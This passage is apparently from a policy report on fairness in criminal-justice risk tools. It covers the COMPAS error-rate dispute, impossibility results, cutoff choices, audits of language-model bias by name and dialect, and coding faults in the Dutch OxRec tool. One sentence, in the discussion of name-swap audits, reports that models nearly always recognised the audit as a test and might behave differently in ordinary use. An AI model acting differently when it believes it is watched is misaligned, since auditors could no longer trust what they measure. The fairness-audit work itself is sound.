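ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that its regression had adjusted for later rearrest, criminal history, age and gender, and that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. It also claimed that flagged white defendants were more likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants, which doesn't fit ProPublica's own figures. ProPublica inferred this because a flag multiplied the odds of rearrest by 2.23 for white defendants and only 1.61 for Black defendants. But Black defendants started from higher odds. Multiplying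 their starting odds of 1.06 by 1.61 gives 1.70, or a 63% chance of rearrest, while 0.65 times 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59%, for white defendants. The flag was more informative about white defendants, which is a reasonable but different criticism of COMPAS.

Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They used standards from educational and psychological testing to check whether a given score predicts the same outcome for each group. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Police rearrested 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants with low scores, 56% and 53% with medium scores, and 75% and 73% with high scores. Using regression, they found no significant racial difference in rearrest among defendants with the same score.

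They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which used them before trial, but it doesn't make the errors there less important. Lowenkamp was not a neutral party, because he worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which has its own risk tool. But anyone could check the analysis against ProPublica's public data.

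*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a mistake in those data. People assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped those with no new arrest but kept those who were rearrested, which wrongly added 998 people. Removing them lowers the base rate from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The positive predictive values fall from 63% to 55% and from 59% to 49%, respectively.

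The false positive rates stay exactly the same, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. The mistake left ProPublica's main finding intact but changed the figures that Northpointe relied on. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues both used the faulty file without noticing. Later studies probably have the same problem, since the base rate in Dressel and Farid's sample was 47.6%. If so, the language models that answered "yes" too often on those cases did so by a wider margin than it seemed.

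*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists further problems with the data. For example, the two-year follow-up doesn't measure pretrial risk, because it includes arrests after the original case had closed. The paper also cites a study in which officers' records of race were inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black.

### Why equal predictive value gives unequal error rates

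The two sides' measures are linked by arithmetic. Take a group with base rate p. The number of people correctly flagged is the sensitivity times the number rearrested. If 60% of all flagged people are rearrested, there are 40 needless flags for every 60 correct ones, so the number of needless flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing by the number of people not rearrested gives:

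FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. Suppose also that in both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend (its sensitivity), and 60% of the people it flags reoffend (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
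| Needlessly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of the people who are rearrested in each. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have been flagged as those in the other group.

Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to prove that if two groups have different base rates and a tool's flag has the same predictive value in both, the tool cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same share of reoffenders it misses in each group. The exception is a tool that flags only people who reoffend, since its false positive rate is zero in every group.

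The formula also shows how much of the Broward gap follows from base rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and sensitivity for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, because Black defendants had a higher base rate. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45% because COMPAS flagged a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants, though its higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset this.

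The conflict remains when a tool reports probabilities without a cutoff. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. They proved that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

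The reason takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who aren't rearrested and y the average score of people who are. In a calibrated tool, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate:

p = (1 − p)x + py

Rearranging this gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1.

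An invented tool with perfect calibration makes the conflict easier to see.

| Stated probability | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 400 |
| 30% | 200 | 300 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 |
| 70% | 400 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |

Each predicted probability matches the actual rearrest rate in both groups, but the average score among people who aren't rearrested is 42% in group A and 24% in group B.

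### One cutoff for everyone

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors have argued for applying the same cutoff to everyone, so that two defendants with a 50% risk are treated the same whatever their group. Choosing a cutoff also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a rearrest is r times as bad as a needless flag, the county should flag people whose risk is above 1/(1 + r). Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15, which imply cutoffs from 28% down to about 6%. Using a cutoff of 70% for group A and 50% for group B would give a needless flag more weight when it falls on someone in group A.

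They also object that false positive rates depend on people far from the cutoff, so a county could appear fairer because its police were arresting more people for trivial offences. With a cutoff of 50%, the invented tool's false positive rate in group A is 54%. Suppose police start making many more such arrests in group A, adding 500 defendants with a 10% risk. The tool flags none of them and nobody else's treatment changes, but the false positive rate falls to 28%.

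A single cutoff is only as fair as the scores it is applied to, though. A tool that used only group membership would give everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 30%. Those scores would be calibrated, but a 50% cutoff would flag everyone in group A, including the 100 people whose real risk is 10%. The county therefore has to check that the tool uses the facts that distinguish people within each group. The scores also have to be calibrated within each group in practice, and those on PATTERN's general scale were not.

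### Equal error rates

The argument for equal error rates starts with the people a tool misjudges. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who don't take a side, write that people in the higher-scoring group who aren't rearrested "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for people who aren't rearrested differs between groups by that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If the invented tool's flag meant 20 more days in jail, people who aren't rearrested would spend about seven more days there on average in group A than in group B.

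In Broward County, longer criminal records explained only part of the racial gap in who was flagged as high risk. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the level of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Philosophers have asked whether unequal error rates are themselves unfair. Brian Hedden imagines people split between two rooms, each carrying a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. A predictor reads each label and forecasts the toss, which is not unfair to anyone in either room. But if one room has more coins that favour heads, the error rates will differ between the rooms. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't make a predictor unfair, and that his example rules out every standard criterion except calibration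 within groups as a requirement of fairness.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates more importance. She argues that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a person, while error rates concern how the system distributes the harm of its mistakes. She treats a gap in error rates as a sign of possible unfairness that needs investigating. Her approach seems the better guide for a bail court, where nobody can read a defendant's true risk from a label and the data behind the score come partly from past policing. But Hedden's example shows that a gap alone can't prove a tool is biased.

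Equalising error rates also has practical costs, and there is more than one way to do it.

| Cutoffs in the invented example | False positive rate, A and B | Sensitivity, A and B | PPV, A and B | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both | 54% and 19% | 86% and 57% | 61% and 57% | 1,000 |
| 70% for A, 50% for B | 24% and 19% | 56% and 57% | 70% and 57% | 700 |
| 50% for A, 30% for B | 54% and 49% | 86% and 87% | 61% and 43% | 1,300 |

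Both alternatives nearly equalise the errors, the first by leaving 300 people in group A unflagged and the second by flagging 300 more people in group B. A county that asks a supplier only for "equal error rates" could get either one.

If the county can supervise only 1,000 people, a single 50% cutoff flags 600 of the people whom police will later rearrest. To equalise the false positive rates at 36% with the same number of flags, the county would have to flag some people in group B with a 30% risk instead of some people in group A with a 50% risk. It would then flag only about 565 of the people whom police will later rearrest.

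*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes how much fairness rules reduce public safety. It points out that many critics of these rules accept that arrest data are biased but still argue that fairness means giving up some safety. In the example, the loss in safety is measured as 35 arrests, and how many crimes those represent depends on whom police tend to catch.

### Separate cutoffs

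Separate cutoffs for different groups can bring their error rates closer together, but a better reason to use them is that the same score sometimes corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. ProPublica found that in Broward County, 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who treated high-risk men and women alike would have been harsher on women than on men with the same actual risk. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it.

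Separate cutoffs by race are much harder to defend. In the United States, a court would probably treat them as racial classifications, which the Constitution allows only for compelling reasons. The county would also be treating two people with the same recorded risk differently, which would be justified only if it knew how far its records misstated each group's risk. Chouldechova still thinks giving up equal predictive value is the best compromise available, at least in some cases. The alternative is to keep predictive value equal and give up equal sensitivity. She calculates that matching white defendants' false positive rate this way would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were rearrested, compared with 28% under COMPAS.

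A county can often reduce the problem without sorting people by race, by changing which facts the tool uses. Bao and colleagues give examples of facts it could leave out, such as convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime and hearings missed many years ago. Because different models can be about equally accurate, leaving out such facts may reduce accuracy only a little. The county would need to test the effect on accuracy and on each group.

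### Making a high score less costly

The harm from unequal false positives depends on what a flag leads to. Someone wrongly flagged can lose a job if the flag leads to jail, but if it leads to a text reminder and a bus pass, the mistake costs the county a few dollars. Chouldechova points out that the federal courts' risk tool is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score on it may benefit the person scored.

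When a flag leads to support, missed cases matter more than unnecessary flags. COMPAS missed 48% of the white defendants who were rearrested and 28% of the Black defendants who were, so white defendants would miss out on support more often. The county would have more reason to compare sensitivity than false positive rates.

This approach avoids much of the conflict, but only if the consequence really is mild. Supervision that requires weekly visits is a burden, and someone who misses a visit may end up in jail. A judge who sees a score meant for allocating bus passes may also use it when deciding whether to release someone. To avoid this, the county could keep such scores out of the bail file.

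### When the base rates reflect policing

Every measure so far assumes that rearrest is the same as reoffending. If both groups offend equally often but police catch more of the offenders in group A, the base rates differ only in the records, and the county would be arguing over how to divide errors that resulted from its own records.

Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender, who recalled that in New Orleans three past arrests suggested a white man was "really bad news" but showed only that a Black man lived there. They argue that researchers shouldn't present fairness tests on arrest data as evidence about justice in the real world. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which studies trade-offs between fairness criteria, accepts the criticism and offers its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison. Chouldechova similarly says of her own findings that some people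 recorded as law-abiding had probably reoffended, because American police cleared 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

This is a strong argument against calling a tool fair because its numbers are equal across groups. It is a weaker argument for not measuring at all, because the judges would still make predictions and nobody would count their errors. Differences in policing also do not explain every gap between groups, as victim surveys cited by Laqueur and Copus suggest for violent arrests. But Bao and colleagues cite later research finding that arrest rates for violent offences still vary with the characteristics of the offence, including race. The county should report group differences for violent arrests as well as for all arrests, and treat neither as a measure of actual offending.

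Flores et al. and Bao et al. disagree on much, but both compare tools with existing practice. A tool with unequal error rates could still reduce racial disparities if judges' own predictions were worse.

### Why a language model can't avoid the conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved their result for any way of assigning scores, whether by an algorithm or by people, even if the scores are based on the true risk for each set of facts. It therefore applies to a language model that reads the whole case file. Hiding race from the model doesn't remove the conflict, because the proof doesn't require the tool to have information about anyone's group.

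A more accurate model could wrongly flag fewer people in both groups and narrow the gap between their false positive rates. If PPV and sensitivity both rose from 60% to 80% in the first worked example, the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20% in group A and from 17% to 9% in group B. The gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 11. But group A's rate would still be 2.3 times group B's, because the ratio depends only on the base rates when both groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity.

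Some researchers test whether a language model's answer changes when they change the defendant's race. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) uses COMPAS records to examine how attributes such as race influence predictions of rearrest. Such a test can find a serious fault, but a model that passed it perfectly would still have unequal error rates whenever the other facts in the file led to different average risks for different racial groups.

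### When nobody has chosen the trade-off

A points table at least has a cutoff that a defence lawyer can look up. The lawyer can then recalculate the error rates and argue for a different cutoff. The original may be a poor choice, and cutoffs vary widely. Bao and colleagues cite research in which "high risk" meant a predicted chance of rearrest of anywhere from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool.

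If the county asks a language model whether a defendant is "high risk", the model produces a label, and there may be no cutoff behind it. The share of each group it flags depends on its training, the wording of the request and sometimes chance. In Mallari and colleagues' tests, a warning against discrimination made one model almost stop answering "yes". A warning like that could change the balance of errors for every group without anyone having decided to change it.

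A model can also give the same person different risk labels. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model wrote two lines of reasoning about one COMPAS defendant. One used racial correlations and concluded "high risk", while the other avoided them and concluded "low risk". A second model, which scored the reasoning for fairness, gave the neutral version a higher score. Favoring such reasoning may be an improvement, but it doesn't set error rates for any group. The second model also gave a score of 0.97 to the statement that age, race and sex are neutral factors in recidivism risk, although age is one of the best predictors of rearrest.

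Conventional machine learning has a milder version of this problem. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had "radically different" error rates for different groups. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. The theorems still hold, because other measures must differ between groups as long as base rates do. But a developer who trains only one model may be leaving the trade-off to chance. Once trained, that model will usually give the same answer to the same facts, so the county can measure the resulting trade-off.

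### Putting the choice in writing

The county should have the language model output a probability, never a label. Staff can then correct the probability using local outcomes and apply a cutoff the county has set. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe choosing a cutoff as a normative decision, so officials who answer to the public should make it, not the supplier or whoever writes the prompt.

The written policy should state what a flag leads to, because that determines which error matters most. It should also give the cutoff, the weight that cutoff implies for each kind of error, and the largest gap between groups the county will accept. If a flag can contribute to someone being jailed, a single cutoff on a score that is calibrated for each group seems the most defensible starting point. The county should then check the gap in false positive rates and, if the gap is too large, make the consequence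 milder before considering separate cutoffs.

To measure the result, staff can fill in the Broward table for each group in the county, adding calibration and the share flagged. They should do this for the language model, the PSA and the estimates that judges wrote down before seeing any score. Judges face the same mathematical conflict, so the county can't tell whether the model would make things worse without comparing it with them. These figures cover only released defendants, so they could mislead if judges release one group more cautiously than another.

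Suppose 200 of the county's 600 released defendants are in group A and 400 are in group B, and police rearrest 60 people from each group. If the false positive rates are 30% and 15%, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 8 points. The margin for the gap in sensitivity is about 18 points, because sensitivity depends only on the 60 rearrested people in each group. A county that finds "no significant difference" in sensitivity may have too few cases to detect one, so it should publish the counts and margins and keep adding cases.

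## Testing for bias carried by names, dialect and case narratives

Suppose the county finds that the language model flags Black defendants more often than white defendants. Group totals can't show whether the model responded to the defendants' criminal records or to their names. To find out, the county can change only the name in a file and see whether the score changes.

### What a file reveals when nobody mentions race

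The PSA has no entry for race, so two defendants with the same nine answers always get the same scores. But charges and past arrests still differ between racial groups on average. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) studied felony cases at a large American prosecutor's office. A model given only the alleged offences predicted, with an AUC of 0.63, whether a case involved a Black person.

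A case file contains names, street addresses and physical descriptions, and the arresting officer's name can hint at the neighbourhood. The defendant's quoted words may be in dialect. The officer also chose whether to write that the defendant "walked off" or "fled", and whether he was "upset" or "aggressive". A language model receives all of this. It has no short list of weights that an outsider could inspect for bias, so the county has to test it by changing its input.

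### Changing one feature at a time

In a paired-file test, staff take real files and make two versions of each, A and B, that differ in one feature. They get a probability for both versions and average the differences:

average change = (1/n) × Σ (score for version B − score for version A)

The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of files. Each file serves as its own comparison, so differences between defendants cancel out. The test doesn't require outcome data, so the county can include people whom judges jailed.

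Here are invented results for 200 files, in percentage points.

| Change from version A to version B | Average change in score | Standard deviation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same file submitted twice) | +0.1 | 6 | ±0.8 |
| Name more common among Black men | +0.4 | 6 | ±0.8 |
| Defendant's statement in African American English | +3.0 | 9 | ±1.2 |

The top row shows how much scores vary when nothing changes. The name has no detectable effect, though its true effect could be as large as 1.2 points. Dialect raises the score by 3 points, enough to move a defendant from 33% to 36%, past a 35% cutoff.

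Staff should use several names for each group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, found no racial or sex difference that survived statistical correction in four open-weight models, and traced the one apparent pattern to a single name. It could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions because that test had only six cases. A county that reports "no difference" should also report the smallest difference its test could have detected. Given the spread in the name row, a test with 200 files can reliably detect a gap of about 1.2 points, but one with 20 files can reliably detect only a gap of about 4 points or more.

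A paired test can't find bias that is in both versions. If officers more readily describe Black suspects as aggressive, changing the name leaves the word "aggressive" in place. An average can also hide effects that cancel out, such as a name that raises scores in drug cases and lowers them in fraud cases.

The test also misses a model that is equally harsh to everyone. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, expected to find racial bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave it 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences, varied the suspect's race and name, and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos, each recommending whether to prosecute. The results did not differ significantly by race, but the model consistently favoured prosecution, even when the prompt came from a defence lawyer, the evidence was thin or the researchers had added an unconstitutional search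 or a similar flaw. Pulvino and colleagues point out that this tendency would still most affect groups whom police arrest more often. For a risk score, the county's calibration table would reveal this kind of error.

### The 2024 dialect experiment

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt about the person who said it, without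 ever mentioning race, and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

The researchers also tested 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, since people who speak differently often talk about different things. This version is closer to real files, but it can't separate the effects of grammar from those of topic. The two versions gave broadly consistent results, so the published figures combine them. The 12 models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

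Two of the experiments used hypothetical trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. In one, the defendant faced an unspecified charge, and the researchers checked whether the model gave "convicted" or "acquitted" the higher probability. In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| Outcome the model preferred | African American English | Standard American English |
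|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The conviction gap appeared in all four model families that could do the task. The death-sentence gap appeared in every family except T5, where one version, T5 base, caused the exception and the larger versions followed the general pattern. Results for texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not support a general dislike of non-standard writing as the explanation. A single feature, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", was enough to trigger stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered stronger ones.

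A tweet about a bad dream contains no evidence for a verdict, so any difference in verdicts between dialects reflects the model's associations with the dialect. But the size of that difference is a poor guide to what would happen with a bail file, where the charge and criminal record also affect the answer.

The usual safety training, which uses human feedback (people's ratings of a model's answers), did not solve the problem. The strongest associations GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made were all positive when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, but all negative for the dialect. The researchers also compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the associations models gave when asked directly rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference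 that could easily be chance. Larger models handled the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out openly racist text and reward acceptable answers about race, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat a statement the same way in two dialects. This explanation is plausible, but comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 can't prove it because the models may also differ in other ways.

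### What newer models do with names and dialect

All of those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still show the dialect effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. Replacing a white-sounding name with a Black-sounding one raised the share of "hireable" answers by 3 percentage points on average. Rewriting a text in African American English lowered that share by 31 points.

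Dialect also made the models 15 points more likely to label a message angry and 15 points less likely to label the speaker self-disciplined. The first effect appeared in all 19 models and the second in 16. A bail judge might well consider both traits. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg wrote by applying a list of dialect features, so the effect might be weaker in real statements. He suspects that developers have overcorrected for names in hiring, where bias is easy to audit, and done little about dialect.

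That would fit the null results from tests that change only names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction. The method did detect disparities that the researchers had planted. But the models nearly always recognised a transparent audit as a test, so they might behave differently in ordinary use. Being listed first also helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect measured in the study.

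How the county asks the question also affects bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as aggression and intelligence. The bias grew considerably when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, and naming the dialects made it worse. Ranking defendants in pairs, as Lowe and colleagues did, could therefore amplify dialect bias if the files contained defendants' own words.

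The problem isn't confined to American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports mostly moderate to large effects.

### *LLMs on Trial* and other justice audits

The broadest audit on court cases comes from China. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one attribute at a time in 1,100 judicial documents, producing 177,100 versions of the case facts. They tested 16 models on 65 attributes. Some described the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity and wealth, and others the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers left out cases in which an attribute was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case.

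They measured three things.

- **Inconsistency** is the share of documents for which the sentence changed when the attribute changed. It averaged more than 15% with the models' randomness setting, called temperature, at zero. Models can answer the same file differently even at that setting, so some of this may be noise.
- **Bias** is a change in a consistent direction. The researchers used a regression that compares versions of the same document, with the logarithm of the prison term as the outcome. They tested 96 attribute values, so about five would look significant at the 5% level by chance, and ten or more would do so only about 2% of the time if the tests were independent. Of 15 models, 14 had more significant results than chance would explain.
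- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** is a difference in how far the model's sentences are from the real ones. If men and women both actually received 150 months and a model gave men 100 and women 200, it would be biased but equally inaccurate for both. Again, 14 of 15 models showed a significant imbalance overall.

Where models treated men and women differently, they were generally more lenient to women. They also tended to be harsher on people with rural household registration. Both patterns match earlier research on human courts. Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' actual sentences were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with their rules. Newer and larger models were no fairer, though most of the models tested were small or mid-sized and did not use extended reasoning.

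None of them would have been fit to sentence anyone. Their predictions were off by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the actual sentence. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so many of the predicted sentences must have been far too long.

Other audits find bias in directions a county might not expect. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* collected 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, which on average recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 pairs of scenarios and found that the size and direction of bias varied by model and demographic category, so finding no bias in one model is weak evidence that another is unbiased.

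A role assigned in the prompt can also affect a model's decisions. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors with different backgrounds. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was the opposite of their own. A supplier that tells its model to answer as a particular kind of person should test that wording for bias too.

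### Consistent sentences and fair ones

Human judges' decisions vary a great deal, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites evidence that approving one asylum claim made decision-makers less likely to approve the next. A language model that processes each file separately can't be influenced by the previous decision in this way.

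Models seem to vary less than judges in the sentences they give. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences differed less from one another than the judges' did, and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study presents this as evidence that models can sentence more accurately. But any method that reliably gives a middling sentence will be closer to the average than a typical judge, and if judges as a group are too harsh on some defendants, matching their average reproduces that harshness.

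*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, found that models' sentences correlated strongly with real ones and stayed consistent across repeated runs. Comparing a model's sentences with past ones is a reasonable way to test whether it has learned current practice, but it doesn't test whether that practice was fair.

Suppose ten judges would give the same defendant between 18 and 30 months, with an average of 24, whichever dialect he spoke. Suppose a model would always give him 24 months if he spoke standard English and 27 if he spoke African American English. The model varies less than the judges, but only the model gives him a longer sentence because of his dialect. The extra three months would also apply in every courtroom that used the model, whereas one judge's prejudice affects only that judge's cases.

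Making a model's output more random doesn't remove the bias either. When Hu and colleagues increased randomness by raising the temperature, they found fewer statistically significant biases, probably because the noise made them harder to detect. A county that makes its model more consistent may therefore discover bias that was already there.

### Redacting the file

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built software that removes explicit mentions of race, some physical descriptions, names (including officers') and locations from police narratives. Prosecutors made a first charging decision from the redacted report, then saw the full file and had to explain any change. An expert reader guessing from the redacted reports whether a case involved a Black person achieved an AUC of 0.70. That is better than chance, but not far above the 0.63 achieved using only the alleged offences, which prosecutors have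 to see.

Redaction hardly changed charging rates. The researchers had found little sign of racial bias in that office's decisions beforehand, so there may have been little to correct. California has required a redacted first review since January 2025 (law reproduced by Counsel Stack). In a trial registration also titled *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned a randomised trial with about 49,000 cases at five sites. They aimed to test, among other things, whether removing names makes prosecutors less sympathetic and raises charging rates for everyone. The registration, last updated in December 2024, includes no results.

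For language models, the evidence comes mainly from hiring. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) found that masking demographic information can reduce unfair treatment when models choose between candidates. The report still recommends monitoring results by group. Stanford University's *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* describes plans to use language models to do the redaction, so that it works across many writing styles.

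This kind of redaction leaves the defendant's grammar and the officer's tone in place. The county could rewrite quoted statements in standard English, but that risks changing the evidence. In African American English, "he be drinking" means he drinks habitually, and a careless translation into "he is drinking" changes the meaning to drinking right now. A model may also pick up clues to race that a human reader misses, so the county should ask the model to guess each defendant's race from the redacted file and calculate the AUC of its guesses.

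### Instructions, retraining and extracting facts first

Telling a model to be fair is easy, but Mallari and colleagues' tests on the Broward cases showed that it is unreliable. In the sexual-orientation audit, prompts with general language about legal fairness reduced the gap but did not remove it. Kondapally and colleagues found that a debiasing prompt helped in most cases, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

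Kondapally and colleagues had more success retraining a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced bias on several traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared two. To do the same, the county would need access to the model's weights or a supplier willing to retrain it.

A more promising approach is to have the language model read the file and fill in a fixed form, then use a separate formula to calculate the score from the form alone. Names and dialect can then affect the score only through the answers on the form. Stereotypes are much more likely to influence an answer such as "was hostile to the officer" than one such as "missed one hearing in the past two years", which a clerk can check against the court record. Törnberg's models were making a judgment similar to the one about hostility when they found more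 anger in the same message because of its dialect.

The county should therefore restrict the form to verifiable facts and run the paired-file test on the answers as well as the final score. This gives up some of the language model's appeal, because a form records the reason for a missed hearing only if someone thought to ask for it. A useful question would be whether the file documents a hospital stay on the hearing date, which the county can check with the hospital.

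## Checking that the tool in use is the tool that was tested

Every test so far applies to one setup: a model, its instructions, and the way staff give it files. The results may not hold for a different setup, even one sold under the same name. For more than seven years, Dutch probation services used software that miscalculated the formula researchers had validated, even though the tool was far simpler than a language model.

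### How the Dutch OxRec software went wrong

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The three organisations that run Dutch probation adopted it in 2018, and by 2023–24 their staff were using it more than 43,500 times a year. An officer answers 13 questions about matters such as age, work and drug misuse. The software returns percentages and a risk category, which go into the advice that prosecutors and judges read. For any reoffending within two years, a risk below 30% counts as low and one of 50% or more counts as high. For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

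Before the launch, the developers tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people. It ranked them less well than it had ranked the Swedish prisoners, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.75, and it greatly overstated their risk, so the developers lowered everyone's estimate. The probation services then wrote their own software. The Dutch justice inspectorate read that code for Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026, and found three faults that had been there since the start:

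- The software used the prisoners' formula for people who had not been in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. This made prisoners' scores too low and everyone else's too high.
- It counted people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners.
- In the score for any reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this kind of model, that means drug misuse multiplied the rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77.

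The first two faults cancelled out for people with short prison stays. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners, but the swap then gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Fixing only the swap would have made their scores wrong.

The Dutch version also left out two facts that the Swedish formula used. The probation services dropped migration background to avoid discrimination and instead gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. They had no data on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as free of it and understated the risk of people with conditions such as psychosis. The inspectorate argues that the developers should have refitted the whole formula, because each fact's weight depends on which other facts the formula includes.

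### What the 21% figure means

To measure the combined effect of the coding faults and the missing facts, the inspectorate calculated scores with and without them for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
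| Average error when the score was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when the score was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

These results, about 21% and 6%, are shares of the possible combinations of answers, and each combination counts once, however few people it describes. The inspectorate's report calls them shares of cases, and the government's response repeated that wording. Three of the four possible answers about time in prison are for stays of six months or more, so probably about three quarters of the combinations describe people with stays that long. Such people are likely to be a much smaller share of those whom probation officers assess, many of whom are suspects awaiting trial.

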